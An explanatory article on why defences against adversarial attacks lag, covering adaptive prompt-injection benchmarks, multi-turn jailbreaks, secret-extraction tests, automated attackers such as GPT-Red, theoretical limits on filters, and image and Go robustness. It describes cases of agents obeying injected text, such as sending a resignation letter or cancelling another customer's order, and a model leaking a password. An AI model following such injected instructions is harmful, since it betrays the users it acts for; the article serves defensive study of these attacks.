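A model tested with a single attack can look almost invulnerable. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) used 21 scenarios, each with a task for the model, text that the attacker controls, and a rule for deciding whether the attack worked. In one, the model has to judge a scientific paper and the attacker writes the author's reply to the reviewers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, in 945 contests overall. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could study the earlier responses, while the defending model started afresh each round.

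In the first round, the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against Claude and GPT and 1% against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of contests, and the rates were still rising. (The abstract that Jain and colleagues published with the ICML conference gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%.)

For attackers, learning from failure mattered more than the number of attempts. In three scenarios, attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and none when they could not. Memory also helps the defender. Attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defending model could not see the earlier rounds, and 17 of 54 when it could. An email assistant that handles each message in a new session lacks this advantage.

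Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks. The same sequence of texts worked again in 67% of trials on the same model, but in only 12% on a different model. A benchmark of attacks collected from other models can therefore make a new model look safer than it is.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. In a repeat with more contests, Claude gave away a secret password in 30 of 60, against 6 for GPT and 3 for Gemini. Gemini accepted a forged change to a reviewer's score in 26 of 60, and Claude in none. Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to put its main task first when later text contradicted it. Across six scenarios, this cut successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. It stopped all the forged scores but did not reduce password leaks, which still occurred in 18 of 45 contests. Such a rule does not help much when the model sees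 no conflict between instructions. In one of the leaks, Claude refused a direct request for the password but later printed it while explaining how to encode it.

The models in this benchmark had no tools, and the rates are rough because most combinations of scenario and models had only five contests. Persistence can also help attackers jailbreak models. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models by Cisco, which sells security products. Cisco calls the attacks prompt injections, but it sorts them by content such as hate speech, so many were probably jailbreaks. For GPT-5.4, the success rate was 2.7% with single prompts and 24.7% with conversations. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. Conversations worked less often than single prompts on Amazon's Nova models. On Nova Micro, the rate fell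 from 64.9% to 30.9%.

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for the security company Swept AI, kept up the attack for much longer. They put three secrets in a developer's prompt and let an automated attacker send ten messages a round for up to 500 rounds. An input filter failed badly in round 39, and a written rule never to reveal credentials failed badly in round 49. Tags around the user's text lasted until round 84. Labels giving the developer's prompt the highest priority lasted until round 247, although the model had no special training to follow them. Security rules placed at both the start and the end of the developer's prompt lasted longest, until round 277. In each case a long run of near-failures ended in a sudden large leak, which a 25-round test would have missed.

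Only one defence, an output filter written in ordinary code, had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. It blocked any response containing pieces of the developer's prompt. The test would have missed disguised leaks, because the scoring looked for the same exact strings as the filter. A response that spelled a secret backwards, for example, would have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Still, the filter was the only defence that reliably stopped literal copies, whatever the attacker got the model to do.

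### Classifiers against jailbreaks

Developers train models to refuse a wide range of requests, then add classifiers for the few areas where they expect a jailbreak to do the most damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released with the model in July, describes real-time classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic supplements them with rapid-response procedures, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and controls on who can get an exemption. The cybersecurity safeguards let Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but block the same search in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need.

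Such boundaries are partly a compromise with legitimate users. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model's classifiers intervene 85% less often than those of Claude Fable 5, partly because they allow work on source code. For Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic instead accepted more false alarms for the time being. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), the model's safeguards cover cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model, and they pass most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8. Security professionals and biologists can apply for wider access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but this is the developer's own finding and covers only known jailbreaks.

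Outside the areas the classifiers cover, much depends on the model's own refusals. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without the extra safeguards on 61 malicious programming requests, running each one ten times, and it refused 89% of the time. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in its comparison, though it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

A classifier that looks for weapons or malicious code also does little to protect the email assistant's owner, because an injected instruction to forward someone's tax documents contains neither. Anthropic runs separate classifiers, which it calls probes, to look for injected instructions in the material an agent reads.

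### The laboratories' own figures

In spring 2026, by VentureBeat's count, Anthropic published prompt-injection results for four kinds of tool use, OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, measured on known attacks, and Google published none for Gemini 3.x. Anthropic's figures for Opus 5 are the most detailed available. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, with the models' extended reasoning switched on.

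| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Web browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

Anthropic ran these tests itself. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, an automated adaptive attacker from the security firm Gray Swan. In the coding test, Shade had practised on earlier models, and it might have done better if it had practised on Opus 5. The browsing attacks came from professional testers. Anthropic points out that its attackers could practise on the test scenarios, which real attackers usually cannot do.

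An overall success rate can hide large differences between scenarios. In the computer-use test, attackers succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15. All of these successes came in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one in every 13 attempts succeeded.

A more capable model can be less resistant to hostile instructions. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the browsing attacks worked on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, compared with 0.93% on Sonnet 5. With both a probe on incoming text and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, neither model failed in any of the 129 scenarios. However, the true failure rate could still be about 2%, even if the scenarios resemble what the models will meet in use.

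Results from different dates are hard to compare because the attacks change along with the models. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface had a 78.6% chance of success by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Opus 5 failed in only one of 14 scenarios, which is a large improvement. But in coding, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate even after 200 attempts, and five months later Shade broke the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The most likely explanation is that the attacker had become stronger.

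Comparing companies is even harder. Anthropic's card includes results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built with government institutes and several developers. It consists of 1,130 attacks that people devised in a contest, chosen because they worked on several models. The attacks are fixed and do not adapt to the model under test.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
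| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from a company other than Anthropic, had an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as they are available to the public. This setup does not obviously favour Anthropic, but Anthropic ran the comparison and its own models performed best.

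Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test that Anthropic reports. The small Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). It did worse than Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when it operated a computer through its screen. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that OpenAI's newest generation scored 99.99% for resisting direct injection and 97.13% for resisting instructions hidden in outside content. If the second figure is a rate per attempt, about one attack in 35 succeeds.

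### OpenAI's cycle of attack and retraining

OpenAI has tried to find new attacks before outsiders do and to train its models against them. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this work on the company's browser agent, which can click and type on the user's behalf. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. Before finalizing an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, several times. Outsiders cannot see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over theirs.

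In one attack that OpenAI found, the attacker put an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. When OpenAI finds a new kind of attack, it trains the agent to ignore such attacks, concentrating on those that currently work, and releases the updated model. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the prompt. If it sees outsiders using a new technique, it can put that through the same process.

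By July 2026 OpenAI had extended the method to its general models, as *GPT-Red* (2026) describes. The attacker and several defending models now train together, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The attacker earns a reward for causing a genuine failure, and a defender earns one for resisting the attack and still finishing its task. Without the requirement to finish the task, a model could learn to be safe by refusing to do anything. Because the attacks keep pace with the model, this method is much closer to adversarial training for images than training on a fixed collection of attacks is. Nasr and colleagues note that, for images, only training of this kind has produced meaningful robustness, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

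OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. But on Gray Swan's list of indirect injections, Anthropic found that the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell only from 20.8% to 20.0% between the two models. These results can both be right because the attacks differ, but they suggest that the gains from training against direct injections carried over poorly to indirect ones.

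GPT-Red is also evidence of what a well-equipped attacker could do. After practising in simulation, it attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It got the price of an expensive item cut to $0.50, ordered a new $100 item for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. Keeping GPT-Red private does not prevent others from training a similar attacker.

The cycle makes attacks harder to find, which protects users from attackers who give up after a few attempts or copy old methods, but it cannot show that no working attack remains. OpenAI writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online fraud. It advises users of the browser agent to keep the agent logged out of websites the task does not require, give it narrow instructions, and check what it is about to send or buy before confirming.

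## Why do defences lag behind attacks?

Image classifiers and language models fail in different ways, but researchers have broken most of the defences proposed for either. More money and care would fix some of the causes. Others come from how the models work or from mathematics, so a better-funded version of the same defence will not remove them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

OpenAI compares prompt injection to online fraud, but security engineers more often compare it to SQL injection. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to most databases. For example, a shop's website might look up orders by inserting a visitor's input into the command "find the orders of the customer named ...". A visitor who types a name followed by a fragment of SQL can change this into a command to list everyone's orders, because the database reads the inserted text as part of the command.

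Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's text. The database interprets the command first, then fills in the text as a value. Whatever the text contains, the database only searches for a customer whose name matches it. This protection covers every possible input, so the programmer does not have to foresee particular attacks.

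David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that prompt injection cannot be fixed in the same way as SQL injection. A database handles commands and values differently, so software can keep them apart. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. The request and the CV form one sequence, and the model computes its answer from all of it.

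Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model not to follow instructions in the text after the marker. But the marker is also part of the input, and the model learns from examples how much weight to give it, so this defence can fail on an input unlike those examples. The model also cannot ignore the CV, because the CV has to affect the score. The email assistant has an even harder task, because it should follow an emailed instruction when its user says "do what Anna asks in her message".

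David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its privileges for the attacker. Engineers can fix an ordinary one, but for language models he expects only to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. His argument is about current models, and he does not say a complete fix is impossible. A future design might process instructions and data separately. The lack of that separation also does not account for why image classifiers are so hard to defend, since they take no instructions.

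### What the theorems rule out

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an altered image and classifying it correctly are closely equivalent tasks. Many researchers had expected detection to be easier.

Suppose a detector classifies an original image correctly and, for any version altered by up to 8 levels per colour value, either gives the correct class or rejects the image. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that correctly classifies every version altered by up to 4 levels, without rejecting any. Given a stop sign altered by up to 4 levels, the classifier first runs the detector and returns its answer if there is one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of it for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original stop sign is in that range. Every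 image in the range is also within 4 + 4 = 8 levels of the original, so the detector classifies any image it accepts there as a stop sign.

The search would take far too long for the classifier to be practical, but the proof helps in judging claims about detectors. Miller and colleagues reported a detector with 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of total length 2.9. By Tramèr's argument, this implies a slow classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and 12 implied such a breakthrough, which their developers had never claimed. Most of those developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

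The theorem still allows a detector to cover changes twice as large as a classifier can, and the detector may be practical to run where the equivalent classifier is not. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of 4 never add up to more than 8. The usual measure of a sticker's size, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, lacks this property, so the theorem does not cover stickers. The theorem also does not show that robust classification is impossible, and Tramèr takes human vision as evidence that it can be done.

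A broader hope is that a system could recognise any input unlike its training data and hand it to a person. The road-sign classifier might do this with a foreign sign. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to recognise such inputs from familiar examples alone. They call the task learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the best achievable as the number of examples grows, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated family. They proved that no algorithm can achieve this for the family of all possible data, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap. If the same image could come from either source, the best decision depends on how often each source produces it, and the training examples contain no information about the unfamiliar source.

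Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that OOD detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, and even if the number of examples needed is allowed to vary without limit from one case to another. Any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

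Detection is possible when there is a guaranteed gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. The detector can accept any input that lies closer to a training example than the width of the gap, and reject everything else. This rejects every unfamiliar input and, with enough examples, accepts nearly all familiar ones. Fang and colleagues also found that detection can be learned when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that benchmarks may have such properties, which would help explain why detectors do reasonably well on them. But an attacker can choose inputs that leave no gap, such as a stop sign altered so faintly that it lies right next to a familiar one.

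For language models, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that if training suppresses a behaviour without removing it, some prompt will bring it back. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

Here P₋ produces bad text, P₊ produces good text, and α is the small weight of the bad part. Suppose a prompt consists of sentences that P₋ would be much more likely to write than P₊. Each sentence then raises the odds that the text comes from P₋, typically by a factor of at least e^β, where β measures how differently the two parts write. The model continues the text accordingly. To bring its average behaviour within ε of the bad part's level, on a scale from −1 to 1, a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

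(1/β) (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is one in a billion and β is 7, three sentences multiply the odds of the bad part by about 1.3 billion, making it roughly as likely as the good part. A fourth sentence makes it more than a thousand times as likely as the good part. Making α another thousand times smaller would lengthen the required prompt by only about one sentence, as would generating 1,000 responses and keeping the best.

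Wolf and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B chat, a model that Meta had trained with human feedback. They trained a copy of it to behave badly, then used text from the copy to prompt the original. The original began to behave badly after about three sentences. Putting an instruction to behave well before the prompt delayed this by about one sentence.

The proof assumes that the good and bad parts of the model stay distinguishable however long the prompt grows, and that nobody changes the model while it runs. It does not apply if training removes the behaviour completely, so that α is zero. Capping prompt length would also help, though an email assistant has to read long messages. In a conversation the attacker needs more text, because each refusal by the model counts as evidence for the good part. However, β was about five times larger in the chat model, which was trained with human feedback,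 than in the version without that training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger on purpose.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no fast filter placed in front of the model can block such prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a long computation to open. An attacker locks a harmful request inside a prompt that looks innocent. The model runs long enough to open it, but a much faster filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one.

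This result depends on the unproven assumption that time-lock puzzles exist, and on a model built to solve them. Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived, but answer that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had seemed only theoretical. Their main theorem does not cover a filter that has as much computing time as the model, or one that can inspect the model's weights. A developer can build both kinds at extra expense, but a customer who rents access to someone else's model cannot inspect its weights.

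### What robustness costs

Even an achievable defence may not be worth having. Vassilev and colleagues describe the choice with an idea from economics, the Pareto front. Suppose a developer has four versions of the road-sign classifier, with these invented scores:

| Version | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 30% |
| B | 93% | 60% |
| C | 90% | 55% |
| D | 88% | 70% |

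B is better than C in both respects, so there is no reason to choose C. A, B and D make up the Pareto front, because switching from one to another improves one column but worsens the other. Research can push the front outwards, but a developer with only these four versions has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up.

Whether A or B is better depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. If all errors are equally harmful, B does less harm than A only when attackers alter more than about 12% of the signs. If they alter one sign in 1,000, B is better only if an error under attack does more than about 133 times as much harm as an ordinary one. This could be true of a stop sign at a busy junction, but few operators have the figures to show it. An operator who has never seen an attack will probably choose A, in which case the system's weakness to attack is partly deliberate.

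Accuracy and robustness conflict partly for mathematical reasons. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, for certain tasks, any classifier whose ordinary accuracy exceeds a given level must do badly under attack, and Tramèr's equivalence extends the result to detectors. But people recognise road signs both accurately and robustly, and Bunzel's figures show that robust image models have become more accurate over the years.

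Data may limit defences more than computing power does. For one artificial task, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a more robust classifier needs more examples, however much computation the developer uses. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% accuracy on attacked versions of the training images, but the resulting models are much less accurate on attacked versions of images outside the training set.

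Formal verification is expensive too. According to Vassilev and colleagues, engineers use it mainly where regulations require it, even in fields with long experience of it, such as avionics and cryptography. Every change to a neural network also calls for new proofs.

### Testing against attacks that nobody has invented

The theorems help to explain why guarantees are scarce, but most of the broken defences failed because their developers had tested them only against weak attacks. A defence has to work against attacks that appear after its publication, and its developers can test it only against attacks they know or can invent.

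*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes a contest in which some teams submitted attacks and others submitted defences. The organisers ran every defence on the images produced by every attack, which tested each defence against methods its developers had not chosen. But all the defences faced the same images, so no attack was tailored to a particular defence.

Vassilev and colleagues recommend that researchers who propose a defence also try to break it, but they add that this is difficult and slow, so many evaluations fall short. Researchers also have an incentive to stop testing while their results still look impressive, because another month of attacks may leave them with no defence to publish. Outsiders then do the harder testing, as Nasr and colleagues did with twelve defences for language models.

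It is hard even to tell whether an attack on a language model has succeeded. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language-model security is in a worse state than the earlier work on images. A misclassified image is plainly an error, but "harmful" text has no formal definition. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the output, and many of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is useless. If the defence includes a filter similar to the judge, the two will tend to miss the same harmful outputs, and the defence can score almost perfectly without being effective.

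Finding the worst case is harder too. Algorithms that follow the gradient find stronger attacks than people do with images, but Rando and colleagues found that people still did better than automated methods with text, so a thorough test needs skilled attackers as well as computing time. Automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red may have since narrowed this gap. Comparisons over time are also unreliable, because companies update their models without saying so. If last year's attack now fails, a researcher may not know whether the model has improved in general or the company has blocked that one attack.

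Better practice could remove some of these problems. Companies could keep old versions available for research, and reviewers could require defences to be tested against adaptive attacks. Standard benchmarks would make defences easier to compare, although any fixed benchmark ends up testing only known attacks. Parameterised queries are much more reliable because their protection does not depend on the attack, whereas testing cannot cover an attack that nobody has thought of.

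### Repairing a model

Developers repair a model by retraining it, which can change how it handles inputs unrelated to the flaw. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace which parts of the program use the changed lines, and the rest keeps working as before.

A small example shows why a learned model is different. Suppose a filter for the email assistant gives 1 point each for the words "forward", "invoices" and "urgent", and blocks any message with 3 points. An attacker writes "forward the invoices", which scores 2 and gets through. Retraining on this message raises the weight of "forward" to 2, so the filter now blocks the attack. It also blocks a colleague's harmless "urgent, please forward", whose score rises from 2 to 3 because it contains the same word. Raising the weight of "invoices" instead would have let the colleague's message through but blocked a harmless "urgent: invoices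 attached".

The side effect is easy to see in this filter, but a large language model has billions of weights, and no one can tell from them which abilities depend on which. After retraining the model to resist a new attack, the developer has to test it again for accuracy, usefulness, refusals and resistance to older attacks. Even then, the results cover only the cases tested. This takes time, and the attacker can keep using the attack until the new version is ready.

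The developer could instead add a rule that blocks the exact phrase "forward the invoices". This would not change how the system treats any other message, but an attacker could evade it by rewording the request. Any list of known phrases has the same weakness, and David C warns against relying on such lists. Narrow repairs are predictable but easy to get around, while the developer cannot fully foresee the effects of broad ones.

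Sometimes retraining does not remove the flaw, as with the backdoors that survive safety training. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose work Vassilev and colleagues cite, described a theoretical way to plant a backdoor that no inspection could find. If that proves practical, a buyer could not confirm a repair by examining the model, so it would matter more who had access to the model while it was being built.

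### Staff, tools and incentives

Organisations also fail to use the defences that exist. David C writes that many security professionals with web application experience wrongly assume prompt injection works like SQL injection. A team that makes this mistake may look for a product that stops the attack and then consider the problem solved. Many courses on building AI systems now cover prompt injection, but some do not. These are one official's impressions, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

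Buyers who do understand the risk often lack the information to act on it. Few developers of large models publish key details of their training data, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so customers cannot check where the data came from. VentureBeat found in spring 2026 that published results on prompt injection were also patchy. If customers cannot compare the security of rival models, a company will struggle to win them by investing heavily in security.

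More staff and better information would help an ordinary company, but a lack of them cannot fully explain why defences lag. OpenAI and Anthropic employ specialists, have large budgets and can inspect their own models' weights, yet they still find attacks that work in their own tests.

### The case for patience

SQL injection also remained a practical problem for years. Researchers described it in the 1990s, and by David C's account attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites used SQL but few had defences. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. On this view, today's language-model applications are at an early stage, and much of the gap between attack and defence will close as safe designs become standard.

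The precedent only partly supports this. Web developers were slow to adopt a fix that worked for every input, whereas nobody has such a fix for the language model itself. A habit of restricting the software around the model could spread in the same way. David C recommends, for example, that a model reading text from an outsider should have no more privileges than that outsider. A programming framework could make this the default, as database libraries did with parameterised queries.

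Imperfect defences can also be useful without any proof that they work. Much everyday security only makes attacks harder, and a burglar can still get through most front doors. Marking untrusted text makes injection harder, so an attacker needs more attempts and the defender has more chances to notice. Suppose each attempt on the email assistant succeeds 10% of the time, and the operator notices 1% of the failures and shuts the attacker out. The attacker then has about a 92% chance of succeeding before being caught. If a defence lowers the success rate to 0.1% per attempt, that chance falls to about 9%.

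This calculation assumes that the attacker must practise on the real target and learns nothing from failure. An attacker who has a private copy of the assistant can rehearse on it without leaving a trace, and may then need only one attempt on the real target.

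## Why does a fix for one weakness leave others open?

A defence can work as its developers claimed and still leave a system exposed. It may not cover the attacker's next method, it may make a different attack easier, or it may fail when combined with another defence. Developers can add more defences if coverage is the only problem, but a defence that opens a new weakness or interferes with another can leave the system less secure than before.

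### Changes that a defence does not cover

Randomised smoothing can prove that a classifier's answer will not change if an alteration to the image has a total length below a certified radius, which was 0.64 in the earlier example. If an attacker turns one pixel of a colour image from black to white, its red, green and blue values each rise from 0 to 1. The total length of the change is then √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.73, which is well outside the radius. The classifier will probably still give the right answer, since one pixel seldom matters, but the proof does not guarantee it.

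Adversarial training leaves gaps because the developer has to choose how to measure the size of a change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values. Changing each value by 8 levels out of 255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74 (with values scaled from 0 to 1), almost the same as turning one black pixel white. But the largest change to any one value is 8 levels in the first case and 255 in the second. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels per value gets no training on changes like the white pixel.

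In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that no single network can withstand both kinds of change on a simple artificial task. Suppose an input has one strong feature, which is +1 for most stop signs and −1 for most speed-limit signs. It also has 10,000 faint features, each averaging +0.03 for stop signs and −0.03 for speed-limit signs but varying widely (standard deviation 1).

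A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands small changes to every feature, but an attacker can reverse its answer by moving the strong feature by 2. A classifier that adds up the faint features has the opposite problem. For a stop sign, the sum is about 300, give or take 100, so moving one feature by 2 barely changes it. But lowering every feature by 0.06 brings the sum to about −300.

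Combining the two kinds of evidence does not help. If the strong feature indicates "stop" and the faint ones indicate "speed limit", the input could be a stop sign after the spread-out attack or a speed-limit sign after the concentrated one. These two inputs look identical, so any answer is wrong for one of them. Averaged over both attacks, no classifier does better than guessing. Real images are far more complicated than this task, so the theorem does not show that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

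Tramèr and Boneh therefore also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, allowing either faint changes of up to 4 levels to every value or concentrated changes of up to 2,000 levels in total, enough to turn two pixels from black to white. A network trained only against the faint changes was 71.0% accurate against them, but only 16.4% accurate when the attacker could choose the worse of the two attacks for each image. Training on the worse attack raised this to 61.1%. If resisting one kind of change did not conflict with resisting the other, a single network could have reached 66.2%, the score of a network trained and tested only on the concentrated changes.

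An attacker can also combine methods. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network to resist both faint changes to an image and small rotations and shifts of it. The network was 65.7% accurate when the attacker had to choose one of these two methods, and 56.0% accurate when the attacker combined weaker versions of both. In the same test on MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

A worse failure occurred on MNIST, where a network trained to resist changes measured in three different ways was only 52% accurate under attacks that did not use gradients. It had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which removes faint changes to a mostly black image. But this also left the gradient at zero for many pixels, so the gradient-based attacks used in training could not find the larger changes that would have fooled the network, and it appeared to be learning to resist all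 three kinds of change.

Training against several attacks together is still much better than training against one, but the computation required rises in proportion to the number of attacks. With ten steps per attack, training against one type takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, and training against three takes about 31 times as much. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) proposes a method that needs less computation and covers all the attack types over the course of training without using them all at once. *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022) reports the best results of its time with another variant. These methods may narrow the gap, but the developer still has to choose which attacks to include.

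### Go programs that lost to new opponents

A defence can also fail against a slightly different version of the attack it was built to stop. One example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture each other's stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any person, yet Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring, because KataGo incorrectly evaluates how safe the ring is. The opponent otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

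In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences against this weakness. Go should be one of the easier settings for a defender, because the attacker can make only legal moves and a program does not have to play worse in ordinary games to become robust. People can also teach the defence to novices. The attackers in these tests could query the defended network but not see its weights.

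KataGo's developer had already tried starting a small share of its practice games from hand-built positions with rings. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues added two other defences. In one, they ran nine rounds of training an attacker against the program and then the program against that attacker. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They thought the focus on neighbourhoods might be why KataGo misjudged large rings. They then trained new attackers against each of the three defended programs.

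| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Stones offered as a "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | A long, thin ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring around several small groups | 65,536 | 78% |

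Only the "gift" attack used a new idea. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other attacks all used rings of stones, and a person who can defend against one ring can defend against the others. KataGo learned to defend against the ring shapes it trained on, but not against rings in general.

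Defending against a known attacker took little computation. During the nine rounds, the program quickly learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But training the "gift" attacker took only 6% as much computation as training the program it beat, and training the attacker with the long, thin ring took less than 5%. The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack, and more search sometimes helped. The attacker with the long, thin ring won only 4% of games when the program searched 4,096 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might protect a Go program fully, but this would require a way to find attacks with much less computation.

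### Fixes that make another attack easier

Song, Shokri and Mittal found in 2019 that adversarial training can make membership inference easier. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) cites this result as an example of an unintended interaction. According to *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), the network memorises more about its training images because it has to fit the attacked versions as well as the originals. This widens the gap between its outputs on training records and its outputs on new ones, and membership inference exploits that gap.

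The effect can be large. Tramèr and Boneh's networks, trained to resist two kinds of attack, reached 100% accuracy on their training examples, but the better one was only 61.1% accurate on new images under attack. Someone with an equal mix of training and new images could attack each one and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classified it correctly. The guesses would be right for every training image and 38.9% of the new ones, or roughly 69% overall. The normally trained network was 95.7% accurate on new images without an attack. If it was perfect on its training images, guessing from its correct answers would succeed only about 52% of the time.

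Duddu and colleagues cite a proof by Hayes and colleagues that a larger training set reduces overfitting in adversarial training, and with it the risk of membership inference. A larger network increases that risk because it can memorise more. But adversarial training needs a large network to work well, so the developer cannot simply choose a small one.

Adversarial training can also make a classifier too insensitive to real changes, because it assumes that no permitted alteration changes the correct label. On MNIST, Tramèr and Boneh used a limit of 2 on the Euclidean length of a change, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white (√4 = 2). A network that fully meets this target must output the same label after any four pixels change completely. In some handwriting, four pixels could close the gap at the top of a 4 and make it a 9. The network would still have to label it "4",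 and a robustness test would count that as correct. A road-sign classifier could have the same problem if its developer trained it to ignore patches as large as the strokes that distinguish a 30 from an 80.

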